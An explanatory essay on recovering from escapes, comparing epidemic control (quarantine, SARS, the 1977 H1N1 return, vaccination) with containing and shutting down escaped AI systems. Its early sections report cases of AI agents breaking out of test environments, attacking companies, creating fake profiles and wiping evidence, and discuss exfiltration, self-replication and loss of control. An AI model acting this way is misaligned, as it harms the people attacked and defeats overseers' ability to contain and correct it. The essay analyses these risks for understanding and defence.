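# Recovering from an escape: medical countermeasures against pathogens and the shutdown of copied AI systems

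## What counts as escape and what counts as recovery

Laboratories keep dangerous pathogens behind locks, filters and strict procedures, and AI companies test new systems in isolated computer environments. Both kinds of barrier sometimes fail. A technician might catch the virus under study and take it home, or an AI system might find a flaw in the software around its test and begin to act on other people's machines. Either event is an *escape*: a pathogen or AI system is operating outside the place or limits its keepers set, and someone has to undo that.

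An escape's *recoverability* is how far, how fast and at what cost people can stop it, remove its source and prevent its return. Doctors and public officials have worked on this problem for centuries. They isolate the sick, vaccinate the healthy and treat whom they can, though some epidemics end without much help. The remedies for an AI escape are newer. People can shut the system down, delete its copies and watch for more, but whether this works depends a good deal on what has escaped.

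### What escapes, and how it multiplies

A virus is a physical particle that multiplies inside a host's cells and spreads to other hosts through air, touch, blood or some other route. An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The processors and memory it runs on are called *compute*, and the most capable models need a lot of it. Weights saved on a disk are a *stored copy* and do nothing by themselves. A *running copy* is an instance of the model operating on a machine, and one stored copy can be used to start as many running copies as the available compute allows.

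The escapes that worry people mostly involve *agents*, which are AI models set up to take actions with software tools over many steps. A surrounding program gives the model a task, runs each command the model writes, and returns the result to the model, until the task ends or someone stops it.

A virus does harm where it is, but an AI agent can break into a company on another continent while its weights stay on its developer's servers. The developer can still shut the agent down by turning off those servers. *Exfiltration*, the transfer of a model's weights to a machine its developer does not control, removes that option. The developer of an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download, gives it up on release.

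The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases of a disease, or new copies of a program, that each existing one produces. Spread grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. With R at 2, one case leads to two, then four, and reaches 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. With R at 0.5, a thousand cases lead to only about one new case in the tenth round. A shrinking outbreak can still do plenty of harm. With R at 0.8, a thousand cases produce 800 more, then 640, then 512, and about 4,000 new cases in all before the outbreak ends.

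R doesn't show how fast something spreads, because it leaves out how long each round takes. *Doubling time*, the time in which the number of cases or copies doubles, takes this into account. If each round takes a time T and R is above 1, the doubling time is T × ln 2 / ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm. At R = 2, this equals T. Suppose an infection needs five days to pass from one person to the next, an imaginary program needs an hour to produce its successors, and both have an R of 2. Twenty doublings, enough to turn one into a million, would take the infection a hundred days and the program less than a day. If defenders needed a week to get organised, the infection would have reached only a handful of cases by then, but the program would long since have run out of machines to occupy.

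R depends as much on circumstances as on the pathogen or AI system that is spreading. These circumstances include how many people meet, how many of them are immune, how many computers are vulnerable, and how soon someone notices the spread. Countermeasures work by changing these circumstances.

### Breaking in, breaking out and getting away

Press coverage in 2026 used the term "rogue AI" for events that differ greatly in how hard they are to undo. Sourbut (2026) separates four types in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, worried that people would otherwise talk past each other, overreact to some dangers and underreact to others.

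Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's computer system, by technical means or by tricking a person. Human criminals do it every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from cyberattacks in the trillions of dollars a year but still considers the problem largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and patching vulnerabilities. Breaking out means that an AI system gets out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. In a full escape, the system's weights get out too, and it can run where its developer can't shut it down. In insider infiltration, an AI system abuses trusted access it already has inside an organisation.

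By Sourbut's account, breaking in and breaking out had both happened as of October 2026, while full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps close. OpenAI models broke out and broke in during July 2026, when they left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported another case, found by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in its own tests. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) used the word "escape" in its headline on the summer's events at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Sourbut's terms, those were cases of breaking out and breaking in, where the operator can still shut the models down.

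A virus can escape without any wish to get away, and so can an AI system. Some people object to using the word "escape" for AI because it suggests such a wish. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert blames careless engineers and a system that did exactly as told, and a commentator in Fortune says much the same about the Anthropic case. They may well be right about the causes. Intent, or whatever in a trained model works like intent, becomes important later on, because a system that got out through careless instructions should stop once somebody corrects them, while one with a trained tendency to get around obstacles may also get around an attempt to delete it.

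### Four tests of recovery

Officials who declare an outbreak over may mean that new cases have stopped, that nobody carries the virus any more, that life has returned to normal, or that another such outbreak cannot happen. These are separate tests, and the response to an escape can meet some of them without meeting all.

To stop the spread, defenders must push R below 1 and keep it there until no new cases or copies appear. *Containment* means stopping an escaped system or pathogen from spreading or acting, whether or not anyone has removed it. A patient in isolation is contained but still ill. A model copy running on a machine without a network connection is also contained, but it will resume spreading or acting if someone reconnects the machine.

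Removing the source of an escape requires more than containing it. No infected person, animal or contaminated material can be left that could start a new chain of infection, and for an AI system, every running or stored copy outside its keepers' control must be dealt with. *Neutralization* is the removal of an escaped AI system so that it cannot resume once containment is lifted. Stored copies are especially difficult because a file that nobody is running shows no activity that would reveal it.

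Even the most successful response can still fail the test of repairing the damage. Patients can recover, technicians can restore computers from backups, and companies can change stolen passwords, but any escape that kills people fails this test, whatever happens on the other three. A laboratory infection that kills one technician and ends within a week has therefore done irreversible harm, while a program that spreads to a million computers may have done very little irreversible harm if their owners wipe and restore them all. Software can cause permanent losses too, since nobody can make a medical record private again after a thief has read it. The agents that wiped their traces in the UK tests made repair harder in a more ordinary way, because the people cleaning up must first find out what an intruder touched.

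Preventing a return means dealing with everything that could cause another outbreak or escape. A virus may persist in wild animals or another laboratory's freezer, and an AI model may persist on a single forgotten disk. The software flaw through which the model escaped may also still be open. The developer normally keeps the original model, much as a laboratory keeps its virus stocks after an accident, and may run it again the next morning after repairing the containment. Whether that counts as recovery depends on how secure the repaired containment is.

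### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The definition refers to active loss of control, where the systems themselves undermine oversight. The report sets aside the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. The passive kind involves no escaped system to recapture.

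Recoverability is thus part of the definition. An event from which society recovered easily would not count as loss of control in this sense, so the useful question is which escapes would lead to loss of control, not how easily society could recover from it. The definition also doesn't specify how high a cost must be to count as extreme. A laboratory virus that caused a pandemic and took years of quarantine and vaccination to suppress would arguably fit the same wording.

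Other sources set a much lower threshold. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) classes the summer's break-ins as AI incidents, even where defenders contained them without damage, on the ground that unauthorised access and attempted harm are enough. (This explanation is AI-generated and labelled as such.) The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of a graded scale of loss-of-control risk. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that observers saw the Hugging Face attack as the first real loss-of-control scenario, but adds that its immediate consequences were limited. The attack was a largely recoverable escape, but it was not a loss of control by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people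 regained control and the losses were bearable.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe case. The AI system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and its operators must have deployed it with the access and permissions to do harm. The capabilities they list include autonomous replication, for instance by copying code and weights to new hardware, which could make a system difficult to contain. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed the relevant capabilities only in rudimentary form and in laboratory settings. Part of that judgement was out of date by the summer, when agents were getting past real barriers and into real companies, though the evidence on replication still came from experiments.

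Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI will never have the capabilities this would require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The expectation about monitoring is a claim about whether recovery is possible, and the history of disease control has some bearing on it.

### Where the comparison with pathogens comes from

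On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he said that germ warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and that it may produce global epidemics and affect the health of future generations. He confined American research to defence, such as immunization and controlling the spread of disease, and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the stockpile. He set a stricter rule for biological weapons, which might keep spreading after their user wanted them to stop, than for chemical weapons, which poison people but do not pass from one person to the next. He promised only that the country would never use chemical weapons first.

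Nixon also had other motives, according to Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*. He thought biological weapons were of little use on the battlefield and unreliable as a deterrent, and he hoped that renouncing them would soften criticism of the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. So the episode is weak evidence that fear of an uncontrollable release can by itself make a state give up something it values. It does show that a government considered this fear a good enough reason to state in public, and that it distinguished between weapons in a way consistent with that reason.

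The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that an engineered virus is a better analogy for AI than most, because once such a virus gets out, it becomes harder and harder to contain and the problem keeps growing.

Manheim (2024) makes the fullest case against such comparisons in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. Manheim first compares attack surfaces, the points at which something can do harm. A pathogen attacks the host's body, which hardly changes, has evolved defences and is studied intensively. An AI system could do harm through computers, infrastructure, markets, courts and politics, few of which are understood to be robust. Manheim then compares the resources available to respond. Health systems spend tens of trillions of dollars a year by Manheim's estimate (on health of every kind), and they can redirect much of their effort in a pandemic. Manheim counted at most a few thousand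 people working on AI risk and, on an optimistic estimate, a few tens of millions of dollars in funding. The last contrast is in standards, since doctors and laboratories know which diseases to report and to whom, whereas AI companies at the time had no agreed list of reportable events and no body to receive the reports.

Some of this is now out of date. Incident monitors exist, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary. Manheim's complaint about reporting still partly holds. Booth recounts that Hugging Face reported the July 2026 attack to the local police before it knew whose models were behind it.

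One commenter replied that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and Manheim answered that those hosts are fairly static and well-adapted targets too. Another denied that immunology is well understood, since an immunologist would need laboratory tests and then trials to find out whether a new vaccine peptide sets off an autoimmune reaction. Manheim conceded the uncertainty but argued that those tests and trials are a reliable, if expensive, way to find out, whereas there is no way to verify that an AI system is safe short of deploying it. This is Manheim's strongest point in the exchange, and it bears directly on recovery. Doctors can learn something about the next thousand patients from a vaccine trial, but an AI company learns rather less from a successful shutdown drill because the system might behave differently in a drill.

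A commenter named Steve objected to weighing analogies against disanalogies at all. He argued that whether he and David Manheim are alike has no general answer, since they are extremely alike in a conversation about cardiovascular physiology but probably not in one about taste in films. Steve thinks the same holds for AI and pathogens, and that whether a difference between them undermines an argument depends on what that argument relies on. Manheim agreed that careful reasoners can work this way but replied that most people don't. They say that AI poses uncontrollable risks like pathogens do, or that governments should regulate it the way they regulate pathogens, and leave out the specifics. Manheim did not object to narrower statements, for example that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early in such cases.

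Steve is right about the logic, and Manheim is probably right about how people talk. They disagree less than the post's title suggests, because Manheim still accepts comparison as an analytic tool and was willing to change the title to say that the biorisk comparison is *often* unhelpful.

We can still compare the two cases one remedy at a time. Read narrowly, Carlsmith's remark means that an escaped system multiplies faster than people can remove it, which is a claim about R and doubling time. That could be true of a virus but not of an AI system, or the reverse, or true of an AI system only where spare compute is plentiful. Each medical remedy also depends on certain conditions. A vaccine works only if its target changes slowly enough for the vaccine to keep matching it. Quarantine works only if people can interrupt the contacts through which the pathogen spreads and find carriers before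 they infect others.

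## Quarantine and the natural end of epidemics

When a new disease has no vaccine or drug, health officials can still keep infectious people away from everyone else. *Isolation* separates people who are ill. *Contact tracing* finds the people a patient may have infected, and *quarantine* separates those contacts while they still feel well, usually for as long as an infection could take to produce symptoms. These measures lower R without curing anyone or making anyone immune, and they can end an outbreak if R stays below 1.

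How much these measures achieve depends on when people become infectious. Doctors who isolate patients as soon as a fever starts can prevent most transmission if the disease spreads only after that point. They prevent much less if patients are most infectious on the day before they feel ill.

### The Fraser criterion

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, expressed this as a condition on two numbers. The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the value of R before anyone is immune or takes countermeasures. The other number, θ (theta), is the share of transmission from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them.

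Suppose isolation prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would otherwise follow the onset of symptoms. It does nothing about transmission before that, so each case now infects on average

R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

other people. If officials isolate every patient the moment symptoms appear, ε is 1 and the formula reduces to R0 × θ. Isolation alone can therefore end an outbreak only if θ < 1/R0, which means that the average person must infect fewer than one other without showing symptoms. With an R0 of 3, for instance, less than a third of transmission can be silent. Nothing in this is peculiar to viruses, and much the same condition applies to an AI system that makes copies of itself before anyone detects it.

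Fraser and colleagues used published studies to estimate both numbers for four infections. The last column of the table is their product, the R that would remain under perfect isolation.

| Infection | R0 | θ | R under perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | below 11% | below 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 0–2 |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30–50% | up to about 10 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | 80–100% | 0.8 to 5 |

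The ranges are wide, and the upper limit for influenza comes from a single outbreak in a boys' boarding school, but they are good enough to rank the diseases. SARS is the easiest to control, because even at the unfavourable end of both ranges a case infects fewer than one person before showing symptoms. This leaves a little room for error in isolating cases. At an R0 of 4 and a θ of 11%, isolation that is 90% effective brings R down to 0.8, but if it is only 75% effective, R is 1.33 and the outbreak keeps growing.

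HIV is far harder to control by quarantine than smallpox, even though its R0 may be lower, because people transmit it for years before they feel ill. Influenza is hard to control because it develops so quickly. Symptoms appear about two days after infection, and by the time tracers identify a patient's contacts, many of them are infectious too.

Smallpox lies between these cases. Isolation alone might not control it, but Fraser and colleagues predicted that isolation combined with effective contact tracing would, even at the highest plausible R0. Other modellers had been more pessimistic, which Fraser and colleagues attributed to their assuming far too much transmission from people without symptoms. Tracing helps because it removes people from contact with others before they have symptoms. In the simulations, it cut transmission by up to a further factor of four where isolation was more than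 90% effective. It adds little when θ is very low, because isolation is already enough, or when θ is very high, because tracers need somebody with symptoms to start from.

These results are a best case, because the model has everyone mixing evenly, tracers finding every contact, and no delays. In practice, a patient who spends two days at home with a fever before going to hospital keeps infecting people, and Fraser and colleagues count such delays as an increase in θ. A review by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, treats R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb and lists what they leave out. Symptoms may be too mild or too ordinary to recognise. A pathogen with a short time between one infection and the next leaves tracers less time, even if R0 and θ are the same. For many diseases, a small proportion of patients cause most of the new infections, so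 it is worth tracing backwards to the person or event that infected a patient as well as forwards to the people the patient met.

### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. It began in southern China in November 2002 and spread abroad along air routes from late February 2003. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths, a fatality rate of 9.6%, in its *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015). About a fifth of the patients, 1,706 people, were health workers. On 5 July 2003, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) reported that the last known chain of transmission had been broken, a little over four months after the virus began spreading abroad.

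Bell (2004), in *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003*, attributes the containment of the 2003 SARS outbreak largely to the traditional measures of finding and isolating patients, quarantining their close contacts, and controlling infection in hospitals and homes. In Singapore, the sooner officials isolated patients after their first symptoms, the fewer people those patients infected. Characteristics of the virus also made containment easier. Investigators observed no transmission before symptoms, and most patients were most infectious in the second week of illness, when many were already in hospital. On average, eight to ten days passed between the onset of symptoms in a patient and in the people they infected, which gave tracers time to find contacts.

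Quarantine caught few of Taiwan's SARS cases. Taiwan quarantined 151,460 people, and Hsieh, King and colleagues (2005), in *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan*, found only 24 confirmed patients among them, out of 480 on the whole island. Doctors diagnosed them 1.2 days after their symptoms began, compared with 2.9 days for other patients. So quarantine did help, mostly by making people and doctors react quickly to a first fever, but the other 95% of patients fell ill outside it. It was also poorly targeted. Ten of the 24 were among the 7,921 quarantined family members of patients, while the 95,828 travellers quarantined on arrival from affected areas included no confirmed cases. Hsieh and colleagues could not say whether a smaller quarantine with faster diagnosis would have worked as well.

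Border checks did even worse. Bell reports that Canada, Singapore, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan scanned more than 35 million arriving travellers for fever and found no SARS cases. This is partly because many patients developed symptoms only after entering the country, as 58% did in a survey of 72 imported cases.

The response depended heavily on public cooperation. Officials in Toronto recommended quarantine to 30,000 people and had to issue enforcement orders in only 27 cases (Cetron and Simone, 2004, *Battling 21st-Century Scourges with a 14th-Century Toolbox*). They also supplied food, thermometers, masks and money, without which staying at home for ten days would be hard. WHO described the measures worldwide as "difficult to sustain over time" and said health systems at every major outbreak site were close to their limits.

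They were also easy to undo. Taiwan had only 23 probable cases in its first month. Then, on 9 April, doctors reported a patient at Hoping Hospital in Taipei as a suspected case. She was not reclassified as probable until 25 April, because she had no known contact with another patient. By then the infection had spread among the staff and the hospital had closed. In Toronto the outbreak seemed to be over, and WHO took the city off its list of affected areas on 14 May. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* records that the control recommendations were then relaxed. Canada's last probable patient fell ill on 12 June.

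### Containing a laboratory escape

The same measures were soon needed against actual laboratory escapes. In April 2004 two graduate students caught SARS at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, where researchers worked with the live virus. *SARS Update* (2004), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that one student infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people.

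The outbreak could easily have spread further. According to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004), doctors at seven hospitals had treated or assessed patients in open wards before anyone suspected SARS, and two patients had travelled long distances by train. Officials isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people in Beijing. Nobody reported another case after 29 April, and in mid-May WHO said that the outbreak appeared to be contained. The first student had infected two people and those two had infected five, so R was at least 2 in both rounds. It fell to zero in the next round, after doctors knew they were dealing with SARS.

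In *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*, Fleck counts this as the third of four SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories since July 2003. In the two earlier outbreaks, in Singapore and Taiwan, a single person was infected each time, recovered and infected nobody else. Because most people with SARS infected nobody and a few infected many, an escape could end by luck. Thompson and colleagues warn against mistaking such luck for control, since the next escape from the same laboratory may not end the same way.

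Influenza would be harder to contain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) simulates such an escape and a response that includes tracing, household quarantine and the closure of 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. When R0 is below 1.5, fewer than one in ten simulated escapes leads to an epidemic, and most of those epidemics occur because nobody notices the outbreak in time. When someone does, containment almost always works, typically after only three people have caught the virus. The rarer, larger outbreaks that are contained require more effort, with up to 58 traced cases and some 500 people in isolation. These results assume a low R0, and a more transmissible strain would leave much less time to respond.

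### COVID-19

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is closely related to the SARS virus. Governments fought it with the same tools on a far greater scale, but it is still circulating. The main difference seems to be in θ. In *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 59% of all transmission was silent, with 35% coming from people who had not yet developed symptoms and 24% from people who never did. By the Fraser criterion, isolation alone could then succeed only if R0 were below 1.7. At an R0 of 2.2, even perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would leave R at 1.3.

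The 59% comes from a simple model with assumed inputs, not a direct count. When Johansson and colleagues varied the inputs, most plausible combinations gave at least 50%, but the most conservative gave little more than 25%. *Harnessing peak transmission around symptom onset* (2021) reports estimates by other researchers from 18% to over 50%. At the low end of that range, perfect isolation would have been enough. Isolation wasn't enough in practice, but this doesn't prove the high estimates right, because isolation was never perfect. People who went to work while waiting two days for a test result had much the same effect as people without symptoms.

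Contact tracing could in principle have closed the gap. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* (2023), a systematic review, includes models in which tracing lowers R from 2.2 to 0.57. To achieve this, officials must isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of the contacts within two or three days of the patient's first symptoms. The review's evidence from actual outbreaks points the same way but is of very low certainty, since places that traced well usually did other things well too. Hong Kong had only 1,084 cases and four deaths in the first four and a half months. In *Effectiveness and resource requirements of test, trace and isolate strategies for COVID*, He, Zaidi and colleagues (2021) calculated that isolating the sick and quarantining their households would help a good deal in the UK, but that tracing contacts outside the household would prevent only 5 to 15% of the remaining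 new infections.

Mass testing let officials find infected people who felt well, which they had no way to do in 2003. Where testing and tracing were not enough, governments reduced contact between everybody. Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China tried to eliminate the virus within their borders. Many other countries imposed lockdowns with the more modest aim of protecting their hospitals. A country that eliminates a virus at home must catch every infected arrival for as long as the virus circulates elsewhere, and few could keep that up indefinitely.

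In 2004, Bell predicted that these measures would not completely stop transmission of an infection more transmissible than SARS, but might allow time to produce a vaccine. Thompson and colleagues note that "under control" can mean local elimination, an R below 1, or a tolerable number of severe cases. By the last standard, COVID-19 may well be under control in vaccinated populations, even though the virus still circulates.

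### Burnout and its price

An epidemic that nobody stops also comes to an end, because it uses up the people it can infect. This decline is called *burnout*. A patient may meet as many people in the tenth week as in the first, but more and more of them have had the disease and are immune. If a fraction s of the population is still susceptible, then R = s × R0. Spread stops growing when this equals 1, which happens when s has fallen to 1/R0. By then a fraction

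1 − 1/R0

of the population has been infected. This is the *herd immunity threshold*, and at an R0 of 2 it is 50%.

The epidemic continues past this threshold. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, note that a large number of people are already infected at that point. Each of them now infects, on average, slightly fewer than one other person, so the epidemic shrinks from its peak but infects a great many more people before it ends.

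The *final size equation* gives the total. Suppose that a fraction z of a population of N people catches the disease before it is over. Between them they make R0 × z × N contacts of the kind that would infect a susceptible person. If these fall at random, the average person receives R0 × z of them, and by the standard formula for rare random events the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0·z). Those who receive none are the people who escape infection, and they make up a fraction 1 − z of the population. So 1 − z = exp(−R0·z), or

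z = 1 − exp(−R0·z).

The unknown z is on both sides of the equation, but repeated guessing solves it quickly. With R0 = 2, a guess of 0.5 on the right gives 0.63 on the left. Putting 0.63 back in gives 0.72, then 0.76, and the numbers settle at 0.797, so about 80% of the population catches the disease, not 50%.

If the disease kills 1% of those it infects, it causes about 8,000 deaths per million people, roughly 5,000 from infections before the threshold and 3,000 from infections after it. The infections after the threshold are called *overshoot*, and *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (2023) proves that in this kind of model overshoot can never exceed about 29.8% of the population. An R0 of 2 comes very close to that maximum. Temporary measures could prevent many of the 3,000 later deaths if they slowed the epidemic so that few people were infected at the moment it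 reached the threshold. They could prevent the first 5,000 only by holding the disease off until another source of immunity, such as a vaccine, arrived.

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Total infected | Deaths per million at 1% fatality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 3,100 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 5,800 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 8,000 |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 9,400 |
| 4 | 75% | 98% | 9,800 |

These figures assume that people mix evenly and are all equally susceptible. But the people with the most contacts tend to catch a disease and become immune early, which usually makes the total smaller. The fatality rate, however, may rise above 1% once hospitals are full.

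Without quarantine, a SARS epidemic left to burn out would kill about 76,000 people per million, assuming an R0 of 2 and the 9.6% fatality rate that WHO recorded. The figure might be somewhat lower if mild cases went undetected, but the actual epidemic in 2003 killed 774 people worldwide. Burnout does push R below 1, the first requirement for recovery, but only through the infections and deaths that quarantine is meant to prevent.

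### Why the pathogen often stays

After burnout the pathogen may still be around. Whether it dies out depends on how quickly new susceptible people appear, either through birth or because immunity wears off.

After an epidemic, births add new susceptible people slowly. If R0 was 2, about 20% of people are still susceptible at the end and R is 0.4. Cases can't start rising again until the susceptible share is back up to 50%, which takes about 33 years if people live seventy years on average and births balance deaths. An infection that lasts a week or two would have to survive hundreds of rounds of transmission in the meantime, with R well below 1 for most of them.

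So in theory many diseases should disappear after their first big epidemic. Parsons, Bolker and colleagues (2024) calculated the chance of this in *The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model*, where "burnout" has the narrower meaning of complete extinction after a major epidemic. They found extinction almost certain for a typical short infection that leaves lasting immunity, in a well-mixed population of realistic size. Births therefore can't fully explain why common diseases persist. One likely reason is that the world is not well mixed. An epidemic ends in one city while it is still growing in another, and travellers carry the infection back once enough children have been born.

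Loss of immunity replenishes the pool of susceptible people much faster than births do. When the same group included it in their model, in *The probability that an emerging infectious disease will burn out* (2024), they concluded that SARS-CoV-2 was almost certain to persist once it had been allowed to take off. In the simulations that Marenduzzo, Brown and colleagues describe in *Oscillation in the SIRS model* (2025), an epidemic sweeps through, leaves a few scattered infections, and returns when enough people have lost their immunity, even without a new season or a more infectious variant. They infer from the timing of the omicron waves of COVID-19 that immunity lasts about ten weeks. That is a guess from a very simple model, and the steady appearance of new variants probably explains part of the pattern, but even if immunity lasted two years, its loss would still far outpace births.

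A pathogen can also survive in animals, where it can keep circulating however many people are immune, and later infect people again. In December 2003 and January 2004, months after the last chain of human SARS transmission had ended, four people in Guangdong province fell ill with the disease. Their illness was mild, and they infected nobody else. According to WHO, they had presumably caught it from a source in the environment. Contact tracing in the summer of 2003 could not have prevented infections from such a source.

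### The return of H1N1 in 1977

Finally, a pathogen can survive in a laboratory freezer after it has stopped circulating. The H1N1 subtype of influenza circulated among people for four decades after the pandemic of 1918. In 1957 a new subtype, H2N2, caused a pandemic, and H1N1 disappeared for twenty years. In May and June 1977, scientists in northern China isolated H1N1 again. It reached the Soviet Union within months and then spread around the world.

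Most patients were younger than about 20 or 25. Older people had been exposed to H1N1 before 1957 and were still largely protected, but people born since then had not been exposed. The illness was mostly mild in the young, although *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes excess deaths among older people and global estimates that vary widely.

The evidence that human activity reintroduced the 1977 influenza virus is genetic. Influenza mutates constantly as it passes from person to person, so two decades of circulation should have changed it a great deal. But *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* (2024) describes the genes of the 1977 virus as almost identical to those of strains from 1950. *From where did the 2009 'swine-origin' influenza A virus (H1N1) emerge?* (2009) concludes that the virus had not been replicating in between and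 had probably spent those years in a laboratory freezer. A natural process that would preserve the virus this way is hard to think of, since influenza viruses aren't known to lie dormant in people for decades.

It is less clear how the virus escaped from storage. A laboratory worker may have caught it, or someone may have tested a live vaccine that was not weak enough. Some evidence suggests a vaccine. Many of the 1977 isolates were sensitive to temperature, a property that vaccine makers deliberately bred into weakened live strains, though not all isolates had it. Also, in April 1976, experts at a WHO meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, because they had heard that several investigators outside Western Europe planned to develop and test them. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) recounts this warning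 and attributes the outbreak a year later to probable human negligence.

No government or laboratory has supplied a confirmed account. *Epidemiological indicators* calls the event an accidental release without qualification, whereas *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* (2024) says that the theories about stored samples remain unconfirmed. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the genetic evidence makes it very likely that people had stored the virus. Nobody has established which freezer it came from or whether it left through an accident or a vaccine trial.

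Nobody contained the virus after it escaped, either. New pandemic strains had always replaced the dominant subtype before, but H1N1 circulated alongside H3N2, and H1 viruses were still circulating in the mid-2000s. A single stored sample had brought back an extinct virus, which then caused infections for decades. The sample infected nobody while it was in the freezer, so no disease surveillance system could have found it.

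H2N2 could return in the same way. It disappeared after 1968, and people born since then have not been exposed to it. In 2005 health authorities learned that test kits sent to laboratories in 18 countries contained live H2N2 by mistake. WHO and the CDC told the laboratories to destroy every sample, and in May they recommended stricter safety levels for work with the virus.

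## Vaccines and treatment

A vaccine reduces the number of susceptible people, as burnout does, but without making them ill. It exposes the immune system to a weakened form or a harmless part of the pathogen, so that the body can respond quickly to a later infection. Each vaccination leaves the pathogen with one fewer potential host, much as patching a computer leaves a malicious program with one fewer machine to enter.

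Vaccination also benefits unvaccinated people, because an infected person meets fewer people who can catch the disease. *Global control of COVID-19* describes a 1923 experiment in which the bacteriologists Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a bacterium. About 97% of the mice died in cages where none were immunized, and 33% died in cages where all were. In cages where a third were immunized, 57% died, compared with the roughly 76% expected if immunity had helped only the mice that had it.

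### Critical coverage

Suppose health workers vaccinate a fraction c of the population, and the vaccine prevents a fraction E of the transmission that would otherwise pass through each recipient. E is the vaccine's *effectiveness against transmission*. Each case then infects on average

R = R0 × (1 − cE)

other people. This falls below 1 once c exceeds

(1 − 1/R0) / E,

the *critical vaccination coverage*. The numerator is the herd immunity threshold, and dividing by E allows for the recipients whom the vaccine fails to protect. With an R0 of 3 the threshold is 67%, so a vaccine that is 90% effective has to reach about 74% of the population.

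If E is smaller than the threshold, no level of coverage is enough, as *The potential for vaccination-induced herd immunity against the SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.7 variant* points out. Giving everyone a vaccine with an E of 60% would still leave R at 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so health officials would also need isolation or some other measure to end the epidemic.

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Coverage needed, E = 95% | Coverage needed, E = 90% | Coverage needed, E = 60% |
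|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 35% | 37% | 56% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 56% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% | 74% | impossible |
| 6 | 83% | 88% | 93% | impossible |
| 15 | 93% | 98% | impossible | impossible |

Measles is in the lower rows of the table. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* estimates that stopping its spread with a 95% effective vaccine requires coverage of about 88% if R0 is 6 and above 99% if R0 is 19. Measles can therefore return if a few parents in a hundred refuse vaccination, especially if they live near one another, because the formula assumes that vaccinated people are evenly distributed.

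E also differs from protection against severe illness, which recipients care about most. The COVID-19 vaccines prevented severe illness much better than they prevented infection, particularly once new variants had partly escaped vaccine immunity, so they could save millions of lives without getting rid of the virus.

### Vaccinating around each case

Few governments would vaccinate three quarters of a country against a disease that appears once every few years. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* makes this case for Ebola in its title. *Ring vaccination* requires far fewer doses. Health workers find a patient, then list and vaccinate that patient's contacts, so that the people the virus would reach next are immune.

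The method comes from the campaign against smallpox. WHO originally planned to vaccinate 80% of the population in affected countries, but in crowded regions the disease kept spreading even where coverage was high. In late 1966 the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues had too little vaccine for everyone in eastern Nigeria, so they asked missionaries with radios to report cases and vaccinated around each outbreak. They stopped transmission after reaching less than half the population. The campaign then used this approach widely.

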